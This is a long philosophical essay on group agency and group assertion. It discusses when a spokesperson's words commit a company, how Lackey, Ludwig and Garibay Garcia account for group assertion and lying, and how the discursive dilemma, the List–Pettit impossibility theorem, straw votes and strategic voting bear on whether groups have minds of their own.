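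Suppose the June repayment doesn't arrive. In a 2014 passage that Townsend quotes, Pettit sets out what a spokesperson can do when her group doesn't do what she said it would. She can resign. If she stays, she can offer an excuse, such as a breakdown in the payment system, or apologise on the group's behalf. She can't stay in her post and say that she had studied the company carefully and mistakenly concluded that it meant to pay, although a financial journalist who had predicted the repayment could say that.

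This seems right for the officers, who had the power to settle the matter. It is harder to apply to a press officer who reads in the minutes that a plant will close in May and announces March by mistake. She *has* misread the evidence about what the company decided, and companies do correct such mistakes. Pettit can reply that the board is the voice here and that the press officer only passes on the board's decision. In his handout he says that anyone in an authorised position can avow or pledge the group's attitudes, which leaves open whether authority to announce a date includes authority to set one. The mill, which sold its lorries in February, may hold the bakery responsible either way.

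A group can also commit itself without anyone speaking for it. Everybody expects companies to keep their promises and respect other people's property, and companies know this. Pettit argues that a company that doesn't object to this expectation has in effect pledged to meet it. If the bakery were caught taking flour from a competitor's warehouse, it couldn't excuse itself by saying it had intended not to steal but had changed its mind.

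### An announcement that nobody follows

Pettit's explanation of a spokesperson's authority depends on members doing what the spokesperson's words require, but they don't always do so. If the bakery's director announces that the northern plant will close in March, and the plant is still baking in April, what has the bakery avowed?

Whether a spokesperson's announcement avows a group's intention depends on what the members normally do. If the staff usually act on the board's announcements, as they did last year when they closed a depot and changed a recipe, then the bakery avowed an intention to close the plant and failed to act on it because the plant manager kept putting things off. The mill can then complain to the bakery. One lapse doesn't show that the intention was missing, just as one broken glass doesn't show that the robot on the table top has no goal.

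Suppose instead that the plants have always run themselves. The managers read the director's announcements in the newspaper and carry on as before. They would have baked the same loaves if she had announced a closure in May, or an expansion. Her words were supposed to get their authority from their effect on what the plants do, and they have no such effect. By Pettit's own reasoning, then, they haven't given the bakery an intention to close anything. If nobody else authorised her either, Hobbes would say that she claimed an authority she didn't have and that her words bind only her. The mill would have a complaint against the director, but it would be unlikely to get enough money from her to pay for new lorries.

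The managers in this second case have neither left the bakery nor openly revolted against it. They still draw their salaries and would not think of themselves as rebels. Pettit's two exceptions cover them only if "revolt" includes quietly ignoring the voice that speaks for the bakery. It is probably simpler to say that they never acquiesced in that voice.

The director may not have known this. She might honestly tell the mill, "I thought they would do as I said." She was wrong about whether her words had authority, not about an intention the bakery already had, so this isn't strictly the misleading-mind excuse. The difference matters little to the mill, since in both cases someone at the bakery misjudged how the bakery would behave. Pettit's claim is therefore best understood as the conditional claim that if the members acquiesce in the voice, what it says about the group's attitudes is an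 avowal. The director, like the mill, has to judge from evidence whether they acquiesce.

Most organisations probably fall between these two cases. Suppose the bakery's staff follow the board on prices, wages and opening hours. Every year the board also declares that the bakery aims to buy only from mills that pay fair wages, but the purchasing department always buys from the cheapest mill. We would excuse the bakery too easily if we used Hobbes's idea of a limited commission to say that the board has authority over wages and opening hours but none over the choice of mills. The staff could then cancel any commitment by habitually ignoring it, and customers who had paid extra for the bread could complain only to the board.

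If the bakery prints the policy on its packaging, cites it when customers ask about wages, and apologises when a newspaper publishes the invoices, it accepts the policy as its own. Customers can then reasonably hold the bakery to its word, much as Pettit thinks others can hold a company to an expectation that it never disowned. But the usual explanation of how a group's words give it a goal no longer applies, because nobody has chosen mills so as to make the statement true. The bakery has committed itself to an aim that, judging by its orders, it has never had.

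## When a spokesperson's statement is the group's own

A bakery that advertises fair wages but always buys from the cheapest mill seems to have stated an aim, though it may never have had it. A customer who complains is objecting to something the bakery said, not merely to something its director said. Yet everything said in a company's name comes from some person with opinions of her own. If a driver said in a pub that the bakery pays fair prices, that would only be the driver's claim. Philosophers disagree about what makes the director's sentence the bakery's statement, and about whether the bakery is then really speaking.

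### A role like the rook's

Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Assertion*, compares a spokesperson to a chess piece. The rules of chess determine how a rook moves, but not which object is the rook. Two players who have lost a rook can use a salt cellar instead, but only if they both accept it as the rook. A gun, by contrast, can fire regardless of what people think of it. A function that depends on acceptance, as the rook's does, is a *status function*. Someone who has to use her own agency to perform such a function, such as a judge, has a *status role*.

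A spokesperson has a status role, and what she says in that role has the status function of announcing a position. On this account, the director's sentence about the northern plant is the bakery's announcement if:

- the bakery has authorised her to speak in its name, through whatever procedure it uses for such decisions;
- she is speaking in that role and conveying a message that the bakery has authorised;
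- the people she addresses know what spokespersons do and that she is one, so that they and the bakery treat the same person's words as its announcement.

Her statement then commits the bakery to acting in line with it. The staff needn't believe it, but they have to treat it as true when they plan for the bakery.

Ludwig doesn't think this makes the bakery a speaker, because he denies that groups are agents. He thinks all the members contribute to what looks like the group's act. If a chess club votes on who will announce its new tournament, even those who vote for a losing candidate contribute to the announcement, since they take part in the vote and accept the result.

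So he uses "asserted" of the club in an extended sense. He thinks we already extend the word a little for individuals. In 2017 Barack Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis denied that Obama had ever ordered surveillance of an American citizen. Obama asserted this *through* Lewis, but he could have been asleep when Lewis spoke, so he wasn't asserting anything in the ordinary sense. Obama could have made the denial himself, though, whereas on this view a chess club has no voice of its own that a spokesperson could replace.

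Ludwig compares talk of a club's assertions to a legal fiction. When a couple adopts a child, some jurisdictions issue a new birth certificate that names them as the birth parents. This brings them under the existing law on birth parents, so nobody has to rewrite that law. Likewise, by speaking as though a club asserts things, people can hold it to its announcements much as they would hold a person to an assertion.

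### The company as the speaker

Jennifer Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, rejects both parts of this account. She denies that a spokesperson needs other people's acceptance, and she thinks the group itself makes the assertion.

Lackey's argument about acceptance concerns a police chief in an almost universally sexist town. He has the sole power to appoint a spokesperson for a murder investigation, and for the first time he appoints a woman, Jane. The townspeople refuse to listen to her, and her fellow officers reject her appointment. Lackey thinks Jane still speaks for the department. Otherwise, prejudice alone could prevent women from ever speaking for an institution in a sexist community. She also doesn't think that members accept an institution's arrangements simply by joining it, since a recruit might join the police to undermine their sexist policies.

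Ludwig replies that she is considering the wrong people, because the chief gets his power to appoint Jane from a legal system that a much larger community accepts. A law is still a law if some people ignore it, though it wouldn't be if nearly everybody did.

This seems to be a good answer about Jane, but it doesn't require the people who hear a statement, or the colleagues who would have to act on it, to accept the person who makes it. Company law might make the director's words the bakery's statement even if all the plant managers ignored them. Townsend takes a middle position. He accepts that the group itself asserts, but argues against Lackey that the audience's response matters.

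On Lackey's own account, a group can assert something in two ways. Its members can coordinate what they do so that they all reasonably intend to convey the message together, as when stranded tourists spell out a call for help in the sand. Far more often, the group has a spokesperson, whose statement is the group's if she meets three conditions:

1. She reasonably intends to convey the information through the content of what she says, writes or signals.
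2. The information belongs to a subject on which she has the authority to speak for the group.
3. She conveys it *because of* that authority, as the group's representative.

If a tobacco company's spokesman tells his wife on holiday that the company ignored evidence about smoking, he doesn't meet the last condition, because he is speaking as her husband.

The spokesperson needn't belong to the group, and may be a lawyer it has hired. Her authority can come from a vote, a contract, tradition or the fact that nobody objects. A protester who tells reporters what "we" think is, on the first day, only giving her own view of what the protesters believe, but after she has done this repeatedly without objection, she speaks for them. Even a bully can acquire authority this way, because Lackey means authority that someone in fact has, whether or not he ought to have it.

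To show that the group is the one asserting, Lackey asks who has the responsibilities that come with an assertion. Someone who asserts something should have grounds for it and be ready to answer a challenge. But the head of a philosophy department who tells the university about the department's hiring plans can do her job well without believing what she says. The department would criticise her if she gave her own opinion instead. If the university asks for reasons, she may have to go back to her colleagues for them. Since somebody is asserting something and it isn't the head, Lackey concludes that it must be the department.

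Ludwig agrees that the head isn't asserting anything in her own voice. He would deny only that the department must therefore be a speaker in the ordinary sense, since her words may commit its members jointly. So the observations about responsibility settle the matter only if being responsible for a statement is enough to make someone its speaker. *Group Speakers* (2020) defends roughly that view, arguing that one is a speaker because one has certain responsibilities, not because one intends to communicate. Whether a group can have these responsibilities as a group depends on whether there are group agents. Ludwig's *What are Group Speech Acts?* (2020) acknowledges that if there were, their speech would need no special theory.

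### Authority on its own

In *Authority and group assertion*, Daniel Garibay Garcia (2025) rejects the usual division of group assertion into coordinated and spokesperson assertion. He argues that it gives neither necessary nor sufficient conditions for a group to assert something.

He argues that it isn't necessary, because some assertions by research groups, which he calls "radically collaborative", fit neither half of the division. An example would be a physics paper with three hundred authors, in which separate teams write up the detector, the data and the statistics, and no single author could vouch for all of it. Lackey counts a sentence that a team composes together as the team's assertion, but she treats an article whose parts were written by different members as only a collection of individual assertions. Yet readers naturally attribute the physicists' main finding to the whole collaboration.

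The division also isn't sufficient, because a group can speak on behalf of an individual. Suppose an actor's four publicists write together, "There will be no divorce." They coordinate their work and all intend to convey the message, so they seem to meet the conditions for a coordinated group assertion. But it is the actor who asserts something about the marriage through them, not the publicists as a group.

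Garibay Garcia replaces the two kinds of group assertion with a single requirement. Speakers, whether one person or several, make a group assertion only if they exercise the authority to assert on behalf of the group. The publicists exercise authority to speak for the actor, so the statement isn't their own. The physicists may lack a spokesperson, but they publish in the collaboration's name with its authority. Garibay Garcia's doctoral thesis, *Groups can speak* (2025), extends this account to all group speech acts. Like Lackey, he thinks such acts belong to the group itself and not just to individuals.

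An account with a single condition is simpler than one with two sets of conditions, but it depends heavily on the notion of authority. Anyone who adopts it still has to settle where a spokesperson's authority comes from, which was the issue in the argument over Jane.

### A question about disease X

Suppose the tobacco company Philip Morris hires an outside spokesperson and tells her its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. At a press conference, a journalist asks her whether smoking causes disease X. Nobody at the company has heard of disease X, so the company has no view on it that she could look up. She answers that smoking doesn't cause it.

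Lackey, who invented the case, thinks that Philip Morris has asserted that smoking doesn't cause disease X. The spokesperson intended to convey this, had authority to speak about the safety of smoking, and was exercising that authority. Groups need spokespersons who can answer on the spot, and this one did what the company hired her to do. Garibay Garcia's condition would presumably give the same result if the spokesperson's authority covers questions the company hasn't considered.

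Ludwig would probably agree with this answer, but for another reason. He ties what a group asserts through its spokesperson to what the group intends to convey, or to something that follows straightforwardly from that. For example, if smoking is safe no matter what, it follows that smoking doesn't cause disease X. But the group doesn't assert every detail of what its spokesperson says. In 2015 Marie Harf of the US State Department said in an interview that she thought there were "a few stages" to defeating the Islamic State. We could report that the Obama administration claimed to have a plan with several stages, but not that it claimed that Harf thought so.

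Lackey's and Ludwig's accounts differ if the company is less explicit. Suppose it tells the spokesperson only that the dangers of smoking are exaggerated, and leaves it to her to answer questions about health. Her answer about disease X is still within her subject, so the company has asserted it under Lackey's conditions. But her answer doesn't follow from anything the company intended to convey, since dangers can be exaggerated and still be real. Ludwig could attribute it to the company only if the spokesperson also had the authority to *make* policy. He allows that a group can give someone this power, much as a person can give a general power of attorney, and that her words can then commit the group to things it never intended.

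Lackey draws the line at a case in which nobody intends to convey the message. Three members of a committee each submit a different claim to an automated system, which combines them and publishes a conclusion as the committee's view. None of the members knows what the conclusion is. She says that this is a group assertion only in an extended sense, because we learn the conclusion from the system rather than from the committee. (*Chatting with Bots* is the title of a 2024 paper that discusses whether a firm asserts things through its chatbot.)

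She supports this by pointing out that the committee's members could learn the conclusion by reading the report, which would be odd if the report were their own assertion. But the directors of Philip Morris could also first learn of disease X by reading their spokesperson's statement, which she counts as the company's assertion. So the oddity can't distinguish the two cases. The difference must be that the spokesperson intended to convey something and the automated system did not.

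### Spokespersons who exceed their mandate

Spokespersons sometimes say things that their groups didn't want them to say. Lackey distinguishes a *rogue* spokesperson from a *bad* one. A rogue lacks the authority for what she says, or isn't exercising it. If a company hired her to talk about smoking and she announces that its favourite film is *Citizen Kane*, she speaks only for herself, and the company can say that it never made the statement. A bad spokesperson has the authority and is trying to represent the company, but gets its view wrong. She might tell journalists that smoking causes emphysema because she wasn't listening at the board meeting. The company has then made that claim and has to retract it.

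So if two spokespersons at the same press conference answer the same question by saying that smoking causes emphysema, and one is a whistleblower while the other is careless, only the careless one's answer is the company's. Journalists can't tell the difference by listening. The distinction also gives companies a convenient defence, since they can claim that an embarrassing answer came from someone who had secretly turned against them.

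Ludwig makes it even easier for a group to disown a statement. He thinks a group can legitimately disavow whatever clearly contradicts what it told its spokesperson to convey, which seems to cover the careless answer as well. It can also disavow details more specific than anything it intended. When the bakery's press officer announced March instead of May, the bakery told the mill, on Lackey's account, that the plant would close in March, but on Ludwig's account it could disavow the date.

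It seems fairer to the mill to say the bakery announced March. The bakery chose its press officer and could have checked her work, whereas the mill had no way to check it. Lackey similarly argues that an individual whose sloppy lawyer accepts a settlement has accepted it, even if she wanted to refuse. She also criticises the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen for requiring that a group not object to what its spokesperson says. With no time limit on objections, a company could undo an assertion years later by objecting to it.

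Ludwig knows that groups exploit this looseness. He describes an interview in which Sarah Huckabee Sanders, speaking for the Trump administration, was asked whether the president disbelieved Obama's denial about the surveillance. She said that she herself wasn't "buying" it and that she couldn't speak for the president. Viewers could take her doubts for the administration's position, while the administration could still say that they were only hers. Ludwig suggests, as a partial remedy, that if a group knows what its spokesperson has said and has had a chance to disavow it, we can often treat its silence as an endorsement.

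### When a company lies

A spokesperson's own beliefs don't matter, so a company can lie through someone who believes what she says. If she disbelieves the company's statement, that alone doesn't make her the liar. Ludwig gives the example of Richard Nixon's spokesman, who said that nobody had put a certain personnel decision before the president. If this was a deliberate falsehood, Nixon was responsible for it.

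A liar normally has to believe that what he says is false. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When do groups know* applies this to the oil company BP, which said the dispersants it used to clean up an oil spill were safe. If BP was lying, it must have believed they were unsafe. So anyone who accuses a company of lying needs some idea of what it is for a company to believe something.

Ludwig tries to do without group belief in the ordinary sense. He says a group's announcement is sincere if its members are jointly committed to acting in accordance with it. A tobacco company might call its cigarettes safe while setting money aside to compensate people with lung cancer. On his account the statement is insincere, which seems right, because the company isn't planning as though the cigarettes were safe.

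Now suppose the company acts more consistently. It puts no money aside, and it hands out free cigarettes to its own staff, although every director privately thinks smoking kills. If the directors and staff are jointly committed to treating the cigarettes as safe in everything the company does, the announcement would be sincere by Ludwig's test. Most people would call it a lie, and a worse one than the first. Ludwig ignores private opinions because a group can honestly adopt an official position that some or even all of its members reject. But agreeing to call cigarettes safe because it is profitable is very different from reaching an honest compromise about where to hold meetings.

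Lackey can explain the difference more easily, because she thinks a group believes something only if at least some of its members do. Nobody in the second company believes that smoking is safe, so the company doesn't believe it either, however consistently it behaves. If the directors' shared opinion counts as the company's, the company is asserting something it believes to be false.

The answer about disease X is not a lie in this sense, since nobody at Philip Morris had a belief about whether smoking caused the disease. Lackey still counts it as an assertion, though an improper one, because the company had neither a belief about what it asserted nor grounds for it. The company may not even notice that it has made the assertion, because her conditions don't require any member to be aware of what the spokesperson said.

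### Whether anyone can believe on a group's behalf

Lackey argues that a group can speak without its members but can't believe without them, because people can delegate speaking but not believing. She can authorise a lawyer to speak, act or even lie on her behalf, but she can't authorise anyone to believe or want something for her. If someone asks where she wants to have dinner and she says "wherever my daughter wants to go", she has let her daughter choose the restaurant, but she hasn't acquired her daughter's desire for noodles.

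This conflicts with Pettit's view that a spokesperson's words can settle what a group believes. Suppose that after the press conference a scientist at the company suggests research on disease X, and her manager turns it down because the company's position is that smoking doesn't cause the disease. If the staff regularly follow the spokesperson in this way, Pettit could say that the spokesperson's answer gave the company a belief. On Lackey's view, the staff are only acting in line with a claim that none of them has any reason to believe.

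Pettit can object to the comparison with individuals. A client already has a mind when she hires a lawyer, so there is something absurd about the lawyer forming her beliefs for her. But Philip Morris had no opinion about disease X for a spokesperson to replace. If a group gets its attitudes by authorising someone to form them, then authorising her is how the group comes to have a mind, rather than a way to avoid the work of having one.

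Lying is a harder problem for Pettit. If a company comes to believe whatever its authorised spokesperson says, it can't lie about its beliefs through her. His best answer is probably that her words have this effect only when the members go along with them. In the company that puts money aside for cancer victims, the finance department isn't following the spokesperson. It may be following a private board decision, which would then settle what the company believes. This allows the company to lie, but only because its members don't follow its public spokesperson. The company that hands out free cigarettes is still a problem, because its staff do follow their spokesperson.

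In his thesis, Garibay Garcia argues against Lackey that anyone who thinks groups themselves perform speech acts must also accept that groups themselves have mental states, and that whatever carries a group's belief can lie outside its members. A company's belief might then be in its files rather than in anybody's head. If he is right, Lackey can't combine her view of group speech with her view of group belief. But this doesn't show that a spokesperson's words are enough to create a belief. It would be strange to say that Philip Morris believed something about disease X merely because a transcript that nobody ever consulted was in a drawer.

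The conflict is less sharp for intentions, which Lackey doesn't list among the things people can't delegate. Her dinner example suggests why. Her daughter's choice of the noodle bar doesn't give Lackey a desire for noodles, but it may well give her a plan to go there. So Lackey could accept that a director gives the bakery an intention to close a plant by announcing it. But if everyone in the kitchen had seen the almonds, the director probably couldn't make the bakery believe its cake was free of nuts by announcing that it was.

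Even for intentions, the director needs the power to decide as well as the power to speak. The press officer only passes on the board's decisions, so when she got the date wrong, the bakery said it would close the plant in March but still intended to close it in May.

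## How a group forms a consistent voice

When the bakery's press officer announced the wrong month, she could have checked the date against the board's minutes. The board had no such record to check its own decisions against, since on Pettit's account those decisions settle what the bakery intends. But a board's members may disagree, so it needs a way to turn their separate opinions into one position.

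The obvious way for a group to form a consistent voice is to vote. Hobbes thought that a majority could speak for a group much as a single representative can, so long as there was a rule for ties. The members could vote on general aims and leave the details to smaller bodies that also decide by majority. Pettit argues that voting can still leave a group with a set of positions that no agent could act on.

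### Three directors and a new plant

Suppose the bakery's three directors, A, B and C, are considering a new plant in the south. They agree that it will pay only if demand there grows (p) and flour stays cheap (q). They vote on p, on q, and on whether both are true:

| | p: demand will grow | q: flour will stay cheap | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | no |
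| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director has answered consistently, but the board has declared that demand will grow, that flour will stay cheap, and that these two things won't both happen. This is an example of the *discursive dilemma*. It arises because A and B form the majority for p, B and C form the majority for q, and only B accepts both.

If the bakery avows all three positions, other people may rely on any of them. The mill might build a grain store in the south because it has heard that the bakery expects growth and cheap flour. A landlord there might let his site to somebody else because he has heard that the bakery doesn't expect both. Whatever the bakery does next, it will fail to act on something it said, and because it avowed these positions, it can't claim that it misread its own mind. If the mill points out the contradiction while the majority on each question is final,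 the directors can give no sensible response, only that they counted the votes correctly. To answer for what it says, the bakery must be able to revise its positions when somebody finds an inconsistency.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already found the same pattern in courts. In one of their examples, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. One judge accepts only that there was a valid contract, another accepts only that his conduct would have breached one, and the third accepts both. The defendant wins two to one if the judges vote on liability, but he loses if they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results.

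Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that groups can run into this problem even if they never vote on connected questions at the same meeting. The bakery's board might vote in January that demand will grow and in April that flour will stay cheap, with different directors in the majority each time. When someone proposes the plant in September, the earlier votes imply an answer, and a new vote may contradict them. Pettit thinks that a group that keeps taking positions will eventually face such a case.

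A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Pettit imagines three employees who own their company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. Each will favour the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each claim. If they vote on each claim and then draw the conclusion from the results, they will commit the company to a sacrifice that none of them supports.

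### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A better voting rule might seem to solve the problem, but in 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule of a certain broad kind can. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out four conditions that such a rule would have to meet when it turns members' answers to connected questions into the group's answers:

- *Universal domain.* The rule works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are consistent and complete.
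- *Collective rationality.* The group's answers are always consistent and complete, so it takes a position on every question.
- *Anonymity.* Every member's opinions count equally.
- *Systematicity.* The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that same question, and it does so in the same way for every question.

The example of the bakery's directors shows why no rule can meet all four conditions. Under anonymity, only the number of directors who accept a claim can matter. Two accept p, two accept q, and two accept that p and q aren't both true. Under systematicity, the board must then treat these three claims alike, however large a vote the rule requires. If it accepts all of them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all of them, it has to hold that p is false, that q is false, and that both are true, which is also a contradiction.

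The theorem shows that a group that wants a guarantee of consistency has to give up at least one of the conditions, and Moen describes what the group would lose by giving up each one. A group that keeps them all can still be consistent, as the group in the example would have been if C had agreed with B. The theorem also does not show that voting usually ends in contradiction.

The board could give up completeness and take a position only when a large enough majority supports it. With three questions, a majority of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency. Fewer than a third of the members then reject any given position, so at least one member must accept all of the group's positions. Because her opinions are consistent, the group's positions must be too. But on a board of three, "more than two-thirds" means everyone, and A, B and C would have taken no position on anything.

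Giving up universal domain means relying on members to disagree in a pattern that keeps the majority's opinions consistent. Suppose they could stand in a row so that, on every question, all those who say yes are at one end and all those who say no are at the other. The majority would then always agree with the person in the middle, whose opinions are consistent. List and Pettit doubt that discussion reliably produces such a pattern, even among experts. They also reject giving some members' opinions more weight than others', partly because it is undemocratic and partly because the group would lose information that only the other members have.

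The remaining option is to drop systematicity, so that the group's answer to one question can depend on its answers to others. Under a *premise-based* rule, the board would vote on p and on q separately and accept whatever followed. It would then expect both growth and cheap flour, although two of the three directors don't expect both. A *conclusion-based* rule would keep the vote against "p and q", but the board would still need some way to decide whether to give up p or q.

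### Taking a straw vote

Fixed rules of this kind can make a group unreasonable. Someone who notices that two of her beliefs imply something incredible may do better to give up one of them than to accept what follows. Townsend quotes Pettit making this point against rules that always protect a group's earlier decisions. Pettit prefers a *straw vote*, which is a provisional vote that members can still revise. Pettit's version has five steps:

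1. The members vote on each question as it arises.
2. They check whether the result is consistent with their earlier votes.
3. If it is, they adopt it provisionally. The directors would adopt p and then q.
4. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict. When the directors vote against "p and q", the set contains all three votes, because any two of them are consistent with each other.
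5. They discuss which of these votes to give up, and reject one or more of them.

The directors can restore consistency in four ways:

| p | q | p and q | Majority votes overturned | Who already held this view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | one | B |
| yes | no | no | one | A |
| no | yes | no | one | C |
| no | no | no | two | nobody |

The votes don't determine which they should choose. List and Pettit also discuss a rule that selects the consistent set closest to the members' own answers. Here that rule excludes only the bottom row, which goes against five of the nine individual votes, while each of the others goes against four. The bottom row might still be right if the discussion convinced everyone that the market research was worthless.

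The group can divide up the work differently. A committee might look for contradictions and then send them back to the members, recommend a solution, or impose one. It could also draw up a list of consistent positions, like the rows of the table, and let the members vote on those. Checking for contradictions is easy when there are only three questions, but much harder when a company has forty years of meeting minutes to check.

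The members may also fail to agree. Pettit says that they would then fail as a group and might have to dissolve it, which seems too drastic for a single deadlock. A board that couldn't agree about the southern market would probably postpone the plant and keep the bakery running. The group would still be an agent, even though it had no settled view on that one subject.

### Borrowed and constructed voices

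A group that lets a dictator or the majority speak for it takes a ready-made voice, or one "off the rack" in Pettit's phrase. The dictator's decisions don't depend on whether the group adopts them, and neither does the majority view on a question once people have opinions about it. Software that reports the majority answer of several AI agents also takes its voice off the rack. But the directors who take a straw vote have to construct the board's position. Their votes don't determine what it will be, and at least one part of it will go against a majority. Pettit concludes that such a group has to make up its mind as it goes along, and that the mind it forms is its own.

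The dictator is an awkward case for Pettit, because he introduces the idea of an authorised voice with Hobbes's single representative. If the bakery's founder decides everything and her staff acquiesce, her words settle what the bakery wants and believes, just as the board's did. Yet Pettit concedes that there may be no group agent here, only an individual who has gained power because other people pursue her desires according to her beliefs. Townsend reports that List and Pettit reach a similar verdict on Hobbes's theory as a whole, namely that anything one could say about such a group, one could also say by talking about individuals.

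So a group can have a spokesperson whose words settle its attitudes without being an agent distinct from that spokesperson. Much depends on what would happen if the founder changed her mind or left. If the staff would follow her into property speculation, and would shut down the ovens when she retired, it is simplest to say she is the agent. If her successor would inherit her loans and her promises to the mill, and the other directors could stop either of them from going back on these commitments, the bakery has positions that are not just hers. Real founders are often somewhere between these two cases.

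It is also unclear where the premise-based rule belongs. It is as mechanical as majority voting, but it can overrule a majority. If the employees' votes on the premises commit them to a sacrifice that nobody wants, they haven't borrowed that conclusion from any member. But they haven't chosen how to resolve the inconsistency either, unless they chose the rule with such cases in mind.

### Whether the group must already exist

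A straw vote works only if the members care whether their group contradicts itself. Townsend argues that they may have no reason to care unless they are already a group agent. In his example, a television station asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. One would replace *Game of Thrones*, another would replace *Mad Men*, and the third wants no change. So a majority wants the diving to replace one of the programmes, but a majority also opposes dropping *Game of Thrones*, and another opposes dropping *Mad Men*. This resembles the directors' votes, yet nobody would tell the viewers to make up their minds, because they merely disagree with one another. Their preferences would be inconsistent only if a single agent held them all.

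Townsend himself supplies part of Pettit's answer. Unlike the viewers, the directors want to achieve something together. Each intends the bakery to succeed, expects the others to do their part, and can see that contradictory plans will get in the way. Individuals can therefore care about consistency before there is any group agent. The viewers would also care about consistency if they pooled their money and bought the station.

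Townsend's main objection returns to the bootstrapping puzzle about how a group could create itself. Individuals may be able to set up procedures together before a group agent exists, but the procedure Pettit favours is a kind of reasoning, in which the members examine the group's judgements, ask whether they fit together and revise them. Pettit thinks that when a person reasons, the person does the reasoning, not some mechanism inside her. Townsend infers that the group must do the reasoning in a straw vote, so it must already exist. He doubts that individuals could intend to take part in creating a group this way, because each would be agreeing to serve as machinery in a larger mind.

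The analogy with a person seems too strict. Three friends who write a letter of complaint together may notice that the last page contradicts the first, and discuss which to change. Each can do this as an individual who wants the letter to succeed. The directors can take their first straw vote in the same way. If they keep taking these votes and the staff act on the results, an observer will eventually have good reason to interpret the bakery as one agent, even if it wasn't one at the first meeting.

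Townsend tentatively suggests that outsiders help to make a group an agent. He draws on Robert Brandom's interpretation of Hegel, in which people acquire certain kinds of status through mutual recognition. For example, someone counts as a good chess player when the people she regards as good players also regard her as one. The members of a group could likewise present themselves to a wider community as a single subject, and would become one if that community treated them as one.

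Recognition by outsiders is more plausibly necessary for commitment than for agency in general. A ring of smugglers can make plans, correct them and survive the arrest of its leader without any outsider suspecting that it exists, but it can't commit itself to people who don't know about it. The mill has to treat the bakery's Monday and Friday letters as coming from the same correspondent before it can complain that they conflict. Expecting such complaints gives the bakery's directors more reason to look for contradictions, which helps keep the bakery consistent. However, recognition isn't enough unless the group also has some internal procedure for deciding what to say. If the television station wrote to its three viewers as though they were one person, they would still have no way to settle on a reply.

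### Explaining the group through its members

A group could form in this way and still have no mind of its own. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, argues that the discursive dilemma can't by itself establish that groups have minds. It shows that a group's positions can differ from its members' opinions. To conclude that these positions are the attitudes of a real subject, one also needs a reason to think that the idea of such a subject is indispensable, either for explaining society or for deciding what to do.

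Roth doubts that social science provides that reason. Many people cannot believe that groups have minds, and plenty of rival theories mention only individuals. So he turns to the people who take part in group decisions. In his example, three colleagues are travelling from the airport to a conference in Chicago, and they will take the train only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. As in the case of the pay rise, each colleague thinks a different condition is not met. If they take a majority vote on each condition, they will end up on a train that none of them would have chosen.

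If each colleague gets on against her own judgement and without any reason to go along, she is being irrational, and it would be strange to base a belief in group minds on how the decision looks to her. If instead she gets on because she intends to stick to whatever the three of them decide, her behaviour makes sense, but Roth points out that her own intention explains it, so there is less for a group mind to explain.

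Pettit's account of acquiescence fits the colleague who intends to stick to the decision. Her intention explains why she follows the decision, but not what the decision is. Someone who knew only that all three would abide by the result couldn't tell whether to look for them on the train or in a taxi. He could tell if he also knew how each of them had voted and the rule for combining the votes. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) uses this kind of possibility to argue that List and Pettit's central inference is invalid: groups may often have to believe what few of their members believe, but it doesn't follow that nobody could predict a group's beliefs from facts about its members.

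The mill rarely learns how the bakery's directors voted, so it still has good reason to treat the bakery as an agent. But this doesn't show that facts about the bakery go beyond facts about its members and their procedures. Roth himself says he is not yet convinced that groups have minds.

He also asks who settles what a group will do. Someone who decides on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday doesn't normally ask herself on Saturday whether to go, unless something has changed. If she habitually reopened such questions, it would be doubtful whether she had formed an intention at all. Suppose a group decides to do something, and the task falls to a member called Andre. Pettit says that individuals decide whether to act in a group's name or in their own. But then Andre, not the group, seems to settle what the group will do.

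Roth suggests that members can act *directly* on a group's intention by treating the question as closed, as they do with their own earlier decisions. People in organisations often behave like this. A plant manager who reads that her plant will close in May normally starts running down the stocks without asking herself whether to do so. She could still refuse, just as the cyclist could stay in bed despite having decided to ride.

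### Votes that members don't mean

So far the members have all voted for what they believe. Moen thinks they often won't, and that we can explain groups better if we stop treating them as agents. He gives the example of a committee that will grant a young academic tenure only if she is a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks she is both, another thinks she is good only at research, and a third only at teaching. If they vote sincerely under a premise-based rule, she gets tenure, although two of the three think she shouldn't.

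The two members who oppose tenure can easily block it by voting insincerely. The one who admires the candidate's research votes that it is poor, and the one who admires her teaching votes that it is poor, so she fails on both counts. The committee's answers are then consistent, so there is nothing to correct. A conclusion-based rule would also have denied her tenure. But suppose the two cared most about having the committee endorse what each of them admires. Under a conclusion-based rule, they would then vote for tenure, against their real opinion, and she would get it under either rule.

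Moen concludes that the result depends on what the members care about, not on the rule. This counts against List and Pettit's argument that groups with identical members could reach different positions under different rules, and that the rules therefore gave a group some control over its own attitudes. Moen doesn't think a straw vote helps either, because he sees the members' discussion of which vote to give up as only bargaining between individuals. Pettit takes that discussion to show that the group has a mind of its own, whereas Moen thinks a mechanical rule would be better evidence of group autonomy if members didn't get round it.

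Insincere votes can also make a group harder to interpret. Moen imagines a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, one to protect the economy and the other to protect individual liberty. To keep the party from adopting the policy, they vote against the claim about warming, so the party denies something that every member believes. An interpreter who treated the party as an agent would look for misleading evidence to explain its mistake and wouldn't find any, because the mistake came from the two members' policy preferences.

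List and Pettit hope that groups can encourage honesty by developing an ethos in which members approve of sincere votes and disapprove of strategic ones. Moen replies that this requires members to know one another's real opinions, to want one another's approval, and to give that approval to honest voters. In the party, most members got what they wanted by voting dishonestly, so they have little reason to disapprove of strategic votes.

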